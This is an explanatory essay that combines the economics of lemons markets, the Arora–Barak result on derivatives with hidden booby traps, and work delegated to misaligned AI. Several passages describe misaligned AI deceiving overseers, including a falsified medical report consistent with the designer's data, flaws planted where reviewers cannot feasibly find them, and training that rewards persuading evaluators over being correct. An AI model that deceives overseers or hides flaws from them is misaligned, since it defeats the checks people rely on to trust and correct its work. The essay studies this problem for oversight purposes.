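# The lemons problem in work delegated to misaligned AI

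## Lemons markets, misaligned AI, and the difference between finding and checking a flaw

In economics, a lemons problem, named after American slang for a defective car, arises when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, owners of better goods decline to sell at that price, and trade shrinks or stops even though both sides would have gained from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do long pieces of work for people can create a version of this problem. An AI that writes ten thousand lines of software may know of a flaw that the person who must accept or reject the software cannot find in the time available. If the AI's aims conflict with that person's, it also has a reason not to disclose the flaw.

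The two situations differ in that a car buyer lacks evidence, because the car's history is in the owner's memory, while the person who receives the software has every line of it and lacks only the means to search it. Working out what follows from this difference requires combining ideas from three fields: the economics of unequal information, research on AI systems with unwanted aims, and computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes.

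### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof chose the car market because it is easy to picture, and did not claim that it was important or that his version was realistic. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a buyer looking it over does not, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

*Complex Financial Products*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the lemons problem with a simple numerical example. Suppose 80% of secondhand cars are good and worth $1,000 to a buyer, and the rest are worth nothing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $800. The $200 difference is the lemon cost, the gap between what good items are worth and what a buyer who fears lemons will pay for them. An owner who would accept $700 for a good car still sells, but one who wants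 $900 keeps it, even though a buyer who could be sure it was good would pay $950.

Those withdrawals lower the share of good cars on sale. Take 100 cars, 80 good and 20 lemons, and suppose half the owners of good cars want more than $800. Once they leave, 40 of the remaining 60 cars are good, and the average car is worth about $667. Owners who want more than $667 then withdraw too, and buyers cut their offers again. If every owner of a good car wants close to $1,000, only lemons remain. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the goods on offer get worse because sellers of good items leave when the price reflects the average.

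The process can stop well short of collapse. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, gives the condition for good items to leave the market. Buyers who cannot tell good items from lemons pay at most λ*w*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*w*<sub>H</sub>, where λ is the share of lemons, and *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>H</sub> are the values to buyers of a lemon and a good item. Good items leave when *v*<sub>H</sub>, the least their owners will accept, is larger than that.

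*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor 2004), a lecture for economics students at MIT, gives a numerical example of the lemons problem. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If 40% of cars are lemons, the average car is worth $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough for good cars to sell. If 50% are lemons, the average falls to $1,500 and no good cars sell. Good cars can therefore still sell in a market with a fair number of lemons, provided buyers value cars enough more than sellers do.

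Akerlof's own example is harsher. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A seller values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every single car ought to change hands. Fix any price *p* up to 2:

1. Owners offer only the cars that they value at *p* or less, which means cars with quality between 0 and *p*.
2. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2.
3. To a buyer the average car on offer is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*.
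4. Since 0.75*p* is less than *p*, nobody buys.

Nothing sells at any price. A higher price draws better cars onto the market, but as Autor points out for the same arithmetic, each extra dollar adds only 75 cents to what the average item is worth to a buyer. Raising the price above 2 brings out no more cars.

If everyone had known the quality of each car and buyers had had enough money, all the cars would have been sold, at an average gain of half a unit each. Akerlof counts that lost gain as a cost of dishonesty. People usually measure this cost by what the victims lose, but he also includes the honest trades that the presence of cheats prevents. With AI, the equivalent of those lost trades is the good work that nobody commissions from a system they can't trust.

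### Misaligned AI and delegated work

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, defines misalignment as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

The assessment describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. This result bears directly on the lemons problem, because such training makes bad work harder to tell from good. Second, a system may learn the wrong thing from good training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that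 always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

We don't yet know whether any AI now in use has settled aims of this sort. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington research institute CSIS finds that current studies have not shown deployed frontier models to hold lasting objectives incompatible with human safety, though experiments have caught models exploiting loopholes and concealing information. This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

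Delegated work is work that one party does on behalf of another. Ross (1973) defined this relationship as one in which an agent acts for a principal in some domain of decisions. Here the agent is an AI. The principal, who corresponds to the car buyer, is an overseer, the person or organisation that decides whether to accept the AI's work.

There is already a great deal of such work. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI now writes more than 90% of the code merged into the codebase of the AI company Anthropic. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Those monitoring figures are about harmful behaviour, and there is little public data on how closely anyone checks the finished work. The same report describes reviewers who face so much output that they must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to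 another AI.

### Hidden type and hidden action

An overseer does not know whether the AI is misaligned (hidden type) or whether it put a flaw into this piece of work (hidden action).

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished hidden information from hidden action and noted that the literature often calls them adverse selection and moral hazard. Both terms come from insurance. Adverse selection occurs when people who know they are bad risks buy more cover. Moral hazard is harmful conduct by a party whose actions the other side cannot observe. For example, people with fire insurance take less care, and a few burn the building down. The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (1999) also separates the two by timing, since the hidden type exists before the two sides agree on a contract and the hidden action comes afterwards.

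In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work through an example of hidden type involving an AI. A designer knows that a risky treatment will help 40% of patients and harm the other 60%. An attribute also splits these patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the designer asks an AI how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. If the 40% group is exactly the group that needs treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the designer treats those patients.

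A misaligned AI reports instead that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and that two thirds of the 60% group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows, and the designer cannot tell that it is false. The designer then treats the whole 60% group, none of whom should have had the treatment. If each correct treatment gains one point and each wrong one loses one, the outcome falls from +0.4 per patient to −0.6. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that earlier economic models of delegation assume the principal knows how far the agent's aims diverge from their own, so those models are little help to this designer.

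In AI work, the hidden action is planting a flaw. A planted flaw is a defect that the AI knowingly put in or left in, while an inadvertent flaw is one the AI is unaware of. Arrow noted that an action stays hidden only if chance also affects the result, since otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result. Software easily meets that condition because well-meaning programmers write bugs all the time, so a failure in use does not show that anyone intended it.

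Arrow also describes a case closer to this one, in which the principal can watch everything the agent does but lacks some observation on which the agent based its actions. An overseer with the full text of a program is in roughly that position, because the AI may still know something about the text that the overseer does not.

The argument depends more on the difference in knowledge between the overseer and the AI than on their conflicting aims. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble between principal and agent. In the idealised economic model, a principal who knows as much as the agent can write a contract that makes the agent behave, however far their aims diverge. And an agent who shares the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing when the two know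 different things. If every flaw in a misaligned AI's work were plain to see, the AI would be only a nuisance, because the overseer would send the work back.

### Why finding can be so much harder than checking

Two parties can hold the same document and know different things about it. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, illustrate this with factoring, the task of splitting a number into smaller numbers that multiply to give it. Multiplying 7019 by 5683 to get 39888977 takes a minute on paper. Someone given only 39888977 would need 5,682 divisions to find a factor by trying every whole number from 2 upwards. Checking a suggested pair of factors is much quicker than finding them, because it takes a single multiplication.

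A computer can find the factors of an eight-digit number almost instantly, but as numbers get longer, finding factors becomes much slower than multiplying them. School multiplication of two numbers with *k* digits each takes about *k*² small steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Finding the factors by trying divisors takes up to about 10<sup>*k*</sup> steps, so the work grows tenfold with each digit added to the factors. A machine that makes a billion divisions a second needs about ten seconds to find two ten-digit factors and more than 3,000 years to find two twenty-digit factors. Multiplying the factors takes about 100 small steps in the first case and 400 in the second.

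Complexity theorists call a task feasible if the computation it requires grows polynomially with the length of the input, *k*, and infeasible if it grows exponentially. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of *k*, such as *k*², while exponential growth has *k* in the exponent, as in 10<sup>*k*</sup>. Because these terms describe growth, an infeasible task can be trivial for a short input, and a feasible one can be impossible in practice if the power is large.

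The time needed to factor a number also depends on the method. Better methods than trial division can factor a forty-digit number quickly. Arora and colleagues give a running time of roughly exp(*n*<sup>1/3</sup>) for a number of *n* digits, which is shorthand for a more complicated function. This grows more slowly than a true exponential but faster than any fixed power, and theorists still count it as infeasible. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no much better method exists for ordinary computers. The belief is firm enough that most electronic commerce relies on it. Quantum computers could make factoring feasible, but Arora and colleagues set them aside because they see no bearing on the problems that their own results use.

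The person who made the number didn't have to factor it, because they started with the factors and multiplied them. Arora and colleagues show how this can affect a sale, using a deliberately silly financial contract. The contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if the last digit of one of that number's factors equals next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number. A seller who built the number can estimate what the contract is worth, but even the most sophisticated bank in the world can't do so from the complete contract.

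This is a computational asymmetry, a difference in knowledge that persists even though both sides have the same document, because one side lacks the computing power for the search needed to learn from it. That side is a bounded buyer, who can only run computations whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the item's size. Every real buyer is bounded in this sense. Further disclosure doesn't help such a buyer, who already has the whole document. More computing power helps a little, and a hint about where to look can help enormously.

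The same can be true of flaws in software. Suppose a routine accepts any 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one of them. Anyone who knows the bad value can demonstrate the fault by running the routine once, but a tester who tries a billion values a second blindly may need more than 580 years to find it. Real reviewers also read the code and would notice a crude special case, so this figure applies only to blind testing. An overseer who wants to know that the work has no flaws has a further problem, because a single input can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none.

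In Akerlof's market, the owner knows the car's quality and the buyer has no evidence of it. In the medical example, the designer cannot expose the AI's lie by thinking harder, because the designer's data does not contain the truth about the patients. The question here is what happens to trade when the buyer has all the evidence and the seller's only advantage is knowing where to look in it. Buyers might still pay less and delegate less, as they do with used cars, or they might ask for simpler work that they can check. Arora and colleagues studied this question in a market where banks sold bundles of mortgages.

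## How sellers of derivatives can hide bad assets from buyers with limited computing power

A derivative is a contract whose payout depends on how other assets perform. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home mortgages into derivatives called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them to investors. Banks knew more about the mortgages than investors did, so this market had an ordinary lemons problem. Arora and colleagues found that packaging can worsen this problem when a bank sells many packages to buyers with limited computing power. Economic theory had predicted that packaging would reduce it.

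### Why pooling should protect buyers

Arora and colleagues illustrate the standard view with a bank that holds 100 mortgages. Each mortgage pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank knows the default rate, but a buyer knows only that it is between 10% and 15%. The pool is worth $90 million if the rate is 10% and $85 million if it is 15%, so a buyer who assumes 15% will underpay by $5 million when the rate is actually 10%.

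To avoid this, the bank splits the income into two claims, called tranches. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million and the junior tranche receives anything above that. The bank sells the senior tranche and keeps the junior one. The senior tranche falls short only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1% at the lower default rate and about 7% at the higher one. (The article gives 99.9% as the chance of full payment at the higher rate, but that figure is for the lower rate.) Even at the higher rate, the average shortfall is only about $150,000. The senior tranche is therefore worth nearly the same at either rate, so the buyer hardly needs to know which rate is correct.

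Buyers can also work out a bank's default rate from what it keeps. Suppose the bank needs cash, and values each dollar of mortgage income it keeps at 90 cents. A bank with the higher default rate can sell its whole pool for $85 million. If it copied a better bank and sold only the senior tranche for $80 million, it would keep a junior tranche worth about $5.2 million, which it values at about $4.6 million. The total would be $84.6 million, so it does better by selling the whole pool. A bank with the lower default rate values its junior tranche at $9 million, so selling only the senior tranche leaves it with a total of $89 million, more than the $85 million it would get for selling everything.

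In *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, DeMarzo (2005) proved more generally that a single CDO is the best product such a seller can design, and that the lemon cost shrinks towards zero as the number of pooled assets grows.

### One informed seller with many products

DeMarzo's seller puts everything into one pool. A large bank has too many mortgages for that, so it has to build many pools and decide which mortgage goes into which. Arora and colleagues model its position as follows:

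1. The seller holds *N* classes of assets with *C* assets in each. A class might be mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores.
2. In a good class, each asset pays 1/*C* with probability one half and otherwise defaults, so the whole class is worth 1/2 on average.
3. In a lemon class, every asset defaults. The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2*n*. Buyers know this, but only the seller knows how many lemon classes there are and which ones they are.
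4. The seller builds *M* products. Each contains *D* assets from *D* different classes, and every asset goes into exactly one product.
5. A product pays a fixed amount if no more than (*D* + *b*)/2 of its assets default, and otherwise pays nothing. The number *b* sets the safety margin.

Everyone can see which asset classes supply each product, so the seller can't hide the makeup of a rigged one. The only information buyers lack is which classes are lemons.

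Someone who bought all the assets without packaging would face a lemon cost of *n*, because 2*n* lemon classes are each worth 1/2 less than good ones. Packaging should reduce this cost if the seller fills the products at random.

In a market with 1,000,000 classes, 100,000 products and 10,000 assets per product, each class has 1,000 assets. If none of a product's assets is a lemon, about 5,000 of them default, and random variation typically moves that number by about 50 either way. If *b* is 600, a product fails only when more than 5,300 of its assets default, which has about a one in a billion chance of happening without lemons.

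Now suppose 4,000 of the classes are lemons, so that *n* is 2,000. A randomly filled product contains about 40 lemons. Half of those assets would have defaulted anyway, so the expected number of defaults rises only to 5,020. The chance of failure is still about one in a hundred million. The seller knows exactly where the lemons are, but this hardly affects what the products are worth.

### The booby trap

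The seller can put 900 lemons into one product instead of filling the products at random. This raises that product's expected number of defaults to 5,450, well above the limit of 5,300. The product then fails about 99.9% of the time, even though 91% of its assets are ordinary.

A seller can do this with so few lemons because chance defaults largely cancel out. In a pool of *D* assets that each default half the time, the total usually stays within a small multiple of √*D* of its average. The safety margin only has to cover a few times √*D*, so a slightly larger number of certain defaults will exceed it. Here √*D* is 100, and the trap contains 900 lemons. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which a bloc of about √*n* of the *n* voters has a good chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes at random.

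The buyer loses much more than the value missing from the lemons. On average, 900 lemons pay 0.45 units less than 900 good assets would, where one unit is twice the average value of a good class. But a failed product pays the buyer nothing, while an intact one pays 4.7 units, so the buyer loses about 4.7 units. The seller keeps whatever the other 9,100 assets earn.

If the seller does the same to about 630 products, the buyers lose roughly 3,000 units, more than the 2,000 they would lose to lemons if they bought the assets unpackaged. Arora and colleagues call the rigged products a booby trap. The other products end up with about 34 lemons each instead of 40, which makes almost no difference because they were already nearly certain to pay.

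Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of a set of products, *F*, as the most that lemons can take from it:

Δ(*F*, *n*) = E[payout of *F* with no lemons] − min E[payout of *F* with 2*n* lemon classes]

E is the average over the assets' random defaults. The minimum is over all the ways to arrange the lemons among the products, because a self-interested seller will choose the arrangement that pays buyers least. As in Akerlof's model, a seller with no lemons must accept the lemon cost or leave the market.

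### Why a buyer cannot find the trap

A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect a booby trap, even without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking for every possible set of 2*n* classes whether any group of products draws on it unusually often. Random filling almost never produces a concentration as strong as a booby trap, so if the buyer finds one, the seller has almost certainly cheated. If the buyer finds none, the products are safe.

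No real buyer could try every set. With only 1,000 classes and 20 lemons, there are more than 10<sup>41</sup> sets. Whether a faster method exists is a well-known question about graphs.

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Draw a point for every product and a point for every class, and join a product to a class if it contains an asset from that class. An honest seller produces a random graph of this kind. A booby trap is a set of products and a set of classes with many more lines between them than chance would put there, which computer scientists call a dense subgraph. The planted dense subgraph problem is to distinguish two ways of making the graph:

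- **Honest (R):** join each product to *D* classes at random.
- **Trapped (P):** secretly pick *m* products and 2*n* classes. Join each of those *m* products to *d* of the secret classes and to *D* − *d* classes at random. Join every other product to *D* classes at random, with a small adjustment so that no class looks unusually popular.

Arora and colleagues assume that no bounded buyer can tell R from P noticeably better than by guessing, as long as the trap is neither too small nor too dense. They require *n* to be larger than √*N* and *m* to be larger than √*M*, each by some small power. They also require *d* to be about √*D*, ignoring logarithms, and *md*²/*n* to be much smaller than *D*√(*M*/*N*). The last condition is needed because known methods would detect a denser trap, for example by counting how often two products share two classes. Substituting *d* = √*D* into this condition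 gives the largest trap the seller can hide, about *n*√(*M*/*N*) products.

The cost of complexity is the extra lemon cost that a buyer has to bear because of limited computing power:

CoC<sub>ε</sub> = max E[Δ(*F*, *n*), *F* from P] − E[Δ(*F*, *n*), *F* from R]

Here P can be any method of building the products that a buyer with limited computing power cannot distinguish from R, honest random filling. More precisely, the buyer's estimates of the expected payout under P and under R must differ by less than ε on average. A buyer who cannot tell which method the seller used has good reason to assume the worse one.

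The seller needs private knowledge to hide bad assets this way, because a bank that did not know which asset classes were lemons could not choose where to put them. But pricing can be hard even when neither side has private information. In *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, Braverman and Pasricha study options to buy or sell other options, assuming both sides have a complete model of the future. Pricing three layers of options to an accuracy of one part in a thousand takes on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> queries to the model. A trader with more computing power would therefore have an advantage even over a counterparty with the same information.

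### What the trap costs for different products

Each product pays about *N*/2*M*, so a trap of *n*√(*M*/*N*) products costs buyers about *n*√(*N*/*M*), ignoring constants. Even if the seller fills the products honestly, buyers could at worst lose a small amount, about *nN*/(*M*√*D*), because the lemons might happen to be the classes that supply about *n*/√*D* of the products. Arora and colleagues derive similar formulas for other products. The last two columns below apply them to the market of 1,000,000 classes, 100,000 products and 10,000 assets per product.

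| What the seller offers | Lemon cost, honest filling | Lemon cost, booby trap | Example, honest | Example, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpackaged assets | *n* | *n* | *n* | *n* |
| Products that pay all or nothing | *nN*/(*M*√*D*) | *n*√(*N*/*M*) | 0.1*n* | 3.2*n* |
| Products that pay less as defaults mount | *nN*/(*MD*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) | 0.001*n* | 0.032*n* |
| All-or-nothing product built from all-or-nothing products | near 0 | *N*/4 | – | – |
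| Tranched product built from tranched products | near 0 | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) | – | – |

The bottom two rows have no example because their formulas need other proportions, such as *M* = *N*<sup>0.8</sup> and *D* = *N*<sup>0.3</sup>.

A buyer of all-or-nothing derivatives who has unlimited computing power bears a tenth of the lemon cost of the unpackaged assets, while a buyer with limited computing power bears about three times the unpackaged cost. The formula gives 3.2*n*, whereas the earlier count of 3,000 units was 1.5*n*, mainly because the formula drops a factor of one half.

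Products that pay less as defaults mount are closer to the CDOs that banks sold. When defaults pass the limit, such a product still pays out whatever its remaining assets earn, so each default costs the buyer at most that one asset. Packaging then reduces the lemon cost even when the seller sets a trap, although the cost is still about 30 times what it would be with an honest seller.

Building products out of other products has the opposite effect. An all-or-nothing version pays *N*/4 unless the number of failed products inside it exceeds a limit. The seller can set that limit between the number of failures expected from honest filling and the number caused by the trap. An honest product then almost always pays in full, while a trapped one almost always pays nothing, and a buyer with limited computing power cannot tell them apart.

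### What fear of the trap does to honest sellers

The formulas above give the loss of a buyer who pays the honest price for trapped products, but a buyer who knows that products may be trapped will not pay that price. To work out what happens then, Arora and colleagues return to DeMarzo's model, in which the seller shows confidence by keeping part of what it offers.

In this example, a good class is worth 1, so a portfolio with no lemons is worth *N*. The seller values assets it keeps at 90% of their worth, so its discount factor δ is 0.9. Up to 20% of the classes may be lemons, and this seller has 10%, so its assets are worth *x* = 0.9*N*. If everyone knew that, it would sell them all for 0.9*N*. Its loss from the lemons problem is how far short of this amount it falls.

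Let *f* be the value of the products that this seller has on offer, and let *f*<sub>0</sub> be the lowest value that the buyer thinks such products could have. In equilibrium the seller offers only a share *q* of them:

*q* = (*f*/*f*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−1/(1−δ)</sup> = (*f*/*f*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−10</sup>

The buyer takes this as proof of quality and pays full value for that share. The seller loses 10% of the value of everything it fails to turn into cash:

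loss = (1 − δ)(*x* − *qf*)

The exponent of 10 makes *q* fall quickly as *f* rises above *f*<sub>0</sub>. Keeping assets costs this seller only ten cents on the dollar, so a seller of bad products could easily afford to keep a small share, and a seller of good ones therefore has to keep a large share to be believed.

| How the seller sells | *f*<sub>0</sub> | *f* | Share sold | Loss, as % of *N* |
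|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets directly | 0.80*N* | 0.90*N* | 31% | 6.23% |
| One ideal pooled product | 0.80*N* | 0.80*N* | 100% | 1% |
| Many products, unbounded buyer | 0.75*N* | 0.76*N* | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many products, bounded buyer | 0.60*N* | 0.80*N* | 6% | 8.54% |
| No sale | – | – | 0% | 9% |

With one ideal product, the seller loses only because it keeps the riskiest part of the income. With many products, a buyer with unlimited computing power checks for traps, finds none and knows the value to within 0.01*N*. A buyer with limited computing power cannot run that check and has to allow for a trap, so for all it knows the products could be worth anything from 0.6*N* to 0.8*N*. A seller whose products are worth 0.8*N* then has to keep 94% of them to convince this buyer of their value, so the loss is almost as large as if there had been no sale.

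In this outcome the buyer pays a fair price for what changes hands, and the cost falls on the seller, even one who filled the products honestly. Publishing more information would not help an honest seller, and it has no easy way to prove its honesty. A seller who had planted a trap could reveal it by naming the products and classes involved, but computer scientists know of no comparably short proof that a graph contains no dense subgraph, and many believe that in general none exists.

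If buyers cannot check the packages, the seller would do better to sell the assets directly, at a loss of 6.23%. Packaging helps the seller only when buyers can check the packages.

Arora and colleagues chose the ranges of value in the two cases with many products for illustration, rather than estimating them from a market, and placed the seller at the top of each range. With products worth 0.7*N*, halfway between the bounded buyer's limits, the formula gives a sale of 21% and a loss of 7.5%, which is less extreme but still worse than selling the assets directly. The calculation also assumes that the seller keeps the same share of every product. Arora and colleagues conjecture that no cleverer pattern would help. They checked two alternatives, including one in which the seller gives away part of the portfolio, and neither helped.

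### How secure the hardness assumption is

Nobody has proved that finding a planted dense subgraph is hard. Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog summary of the result, calls the problem NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. But an NP-complete problem can still be easy in the cases that a bank would create. In a comment under the post, Boaz Barak explained that he and his co-authors assume the problem is hard on average for exactly the graphs in their model. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast general method.

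*Complex Financial Products* notes that many computer scientists found the assumption plausible before anyone applied it to finance, but that it could be false. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* made the same point by publishing code that generates honest and trapped graphs, so that readers could try to tell them apart. The early draft of the paper quoted in the challenge set no lower limits on the size of the trap. The 2012 version adds them and describes its assumption as nearly the strongest that known algorithms allow. A better algorithm would therefore shrink the traps that a seller can hide, which would reduce the lemon cost.

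Much of the evidence comes from a related problem called planted clique, in which someone takes a random graph with *n* points, secretly picks a group of them and connects every pair in the group. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) report in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* that, after decades of work, no known polynomial-time method detects groups much smaller than √*n*. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms cannot detect them.

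Some of this evidence carries over to dense subgraphs. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites a series of proofs that finding certain planted dense subgraphs is at least as hard as finding a planted clique, but the proofs cover only some ranges of size and density. A version closer to the derivatives model has two kinds of point, with lines only between points of different kinds. Ghosal and colleagues say no one yet knows how to derive the hardness of this version from that of standard planted clique. The derivatives result could therefore fail even if the planted clique conjecture is true.

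Another kind of evidence that these traps are hard to find has become weaker. Researchers often test whether any low-degree polynomial, roughly a statistic that counts small patterns in a graph, can separate random graphs from planted ones. If none can, they have usually taken this as evidence that no fast algorithm can either. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that locating planted dense subgraphs with more than about √*n* points can take a very long time, and traps in the derivatives model are in that size range. But *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Kothari, 2025) disproved one general form of the rule, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the form that concerns polynomial time. Both used specially built counterexamples, so finding dense subgraphs may still be as hard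 as it seems. Kothari still treats a failed low-degree test as possible evidence of hardness, but not as a guarantee.

Confidence that a problem is hard can also fall suddenly. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time in its worst cases. The computer scientists who proposed it are helping to organise an independent review. Even if the claim holds up, it would not affect the derivatives model, because OpenAI's method is still slower than polynomial time, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, and it deals with worst cases of a different problem. The episode is a reason to be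 cautious about any hardness assumption that rests mainly on a long failure to find a good algorithm.

### Markets of realistic size

The assumption and the formulas describe what happens as *N*, *M*, *D* and *n* all grow together, and they leave out constants. Arora and colleagues say that most of the effects are already significant when these quantities are in the thousands. The market of a million classes gives reason for more caution. Two honestly filled products there have about 100 classes in common, give or take 10, while two products in the booby trap described earlier would have about 300, because each takes 900 of its assets from the same 4,000 lemon classes. A buyer could expose that trap by comparing all five billion pairs of products, which is a large but feasible computation.

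The overlap would be harder to detect with more lemon classes. But a buyer cannot work out from the formulas alone whether such an overlap would stay hidden in a market of a given size, and a figure such as 3.2*n* is more useful for comparing kinds of product than for forecasting losses.

Real buyers may check derivatives much less thoroughly than they could. Barak noted in the comments at Princeton CITP that practitioners relied on simulating defaults and did not use the best available algorithms. These simulations miss planted dense subgraphs entirely, so sellers could have fooled buyers even with subgraphs too easy to detect for the theorem to apply.

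The model also simplifies the market by assuming that asset classes are independent, that good and bad classes differ sharply, and that the timing of defaults doesn't matter. Arora and colleagues show that their results also hold under the Gaussian copula, a standard industry model in which defaults are correlated. They argue that extra complications should make pricing harder, which seems right for a buyer who must rule out every way a seller could have hidden lemons. Better product design can also reduce the problem, because a seller can't distort some payout formulas with so few lemons.

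### Detecting the trap after the losses

The buyer can find the trap more easily *ex post*, after the defaults, than *ex ante*. In the simplest version of the model, every asset in a lemon class defaults, which almost never happens in a good class. The buyer can therefore identify the lemon classes afterward and see that some products drew on them too heavily. The buyer can also detect the trap if the safety margin is wide, because honest products then almost never fail and nearly every product that does fail belongs to the trap.

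A contract could use this to deter cheating by fining a seller whose products turn out to contain a dense subgraph. But sellers can make detection after the fact harder too. Suppose that default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Lemons still default more on average, at 65% against 50%, but half of the good classes have rates in the same range as the lemons. If the safety margin is also narrow enough for many honest products to fail, the failures no longer reveal the dense subgraph.

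Arora and colleagues have weaker results for this version than for detection before the sale. Their *ex post* hardness result relies on a different assumption from their main one: that locating the dense subgraph is hard before the defaults in a slightly different model of the graph. They then show that locating it remains hard afterwards. In that model, a buyer can easily notice that the graph is not random, because some products contain too many assets, but can't identify the rigged products and so can't prove what the seller did.

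The theory is hard to test against history. If a trap can stay hidden after the losses, no one can tell from heavy losses on a bank's products whether the bank planted one. There is also no public record of banks' derivative trades to check. Barak acknowledged that he and his co-authors had not thoroughly studied the derivatives that banks actually sold.

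## The argument applied to work done by a misaligned AI

No publication appears to combine the lemons model, computational asymmetry and work done by a misaligned AI, so the argument is reconstructed from papers that each cover one or two of them. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) come closest in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*. They argue that many lemons problems arise because determining the quality of something buyers already have would take them too much computation. Volkswagen's diesel engines, for example, ran cleanly in the official emissions test but emitted more on the road. Regulators had the cars and could have discovered this by changing the test.

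Buchsbaum and colleagues extend the point to AI products. If a task has infinitely many possible inputs and the seller knows which ones the buyer will test, the seller could supply a model that is right on those and wrong on all the others. In their account, the seller cheats and the AI is only the product. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the computational side of such markets, although Arora and colleagues had published their derivatives paper several years earlier.

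Other papers leave out different parts of the argument. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's model to AI agents that hire other AI agents, but its lemons are weak models, not misaligned ones. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a misaligned AI that conceals its aims, but its model has no market and no limit on anyone's computing power. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) discusses both misaligned AI and Akerlof's market. Brunnermeier co-wrote the derivatives paper, but he does not cite it or use its model here.

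### Five premises and three predictions

The argument has five premises:

1. The AI knows where the flaws in its work are.
2. The overseer has the complete work but cannot find the flaws in any feasible time.
3. The AI has a reason to leave flaws in.
4. The overseer cannot tell a misaligned AI from an aligned one.
5. The overseer knows all this and sets terms accordingly.

If all five are true, the overseer should pay less for the work, delegate less of it, or ask for work that is simpler or easier to check.

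Suppose a company wants a program that is worth $100,000 if it is sound. The company thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI is misaligned, in which case the program will contain a planted flaw that costs the company $1 million. The program's expected value is 0.98 × $100,000 − 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $78,000, so the lemon cost is $22,000 and the company will pay at most $78,000.

If a trusted human team would leave the company $80,000 better off after its fee, the company should not use the AI even for free. But suppose the AI could also write a simpler program, worth $85,000, that the company can check completely. The company would accept the program if the AI is aligned and reject it otherwise, so this option is worth 0.98 × $85,000 = $83,300 before the cost of checking, which is more than either alternative.

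Experiments can test whether the first two premises are true of current AI systems. The other three premises raise questions about what they mean and whom they describe.

Premise 3 seems to require an AI with intentions, but some of the harm can occur without them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal AI agents that recommend purchases, and makes no assumption that the agent has intentions or even a utility function. It defines "adversarial delegation" as a pattern in the agent's recommendations:

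E[*p*(*r*) | user is wealthy] > E[*p*(*r*) | user is not wealthy]

Here *p*(*r*) is the price of what the agent recommends. An agent that shows this pattern after the user has told it not to is working against the user, regardless of what is happening inside it. Training that rewards accepted work could similarly leave software defects mostly where reviewers seldom look. These defects would count as planted only if the AI also knew about them, but they would harm the overseer just as much either way.

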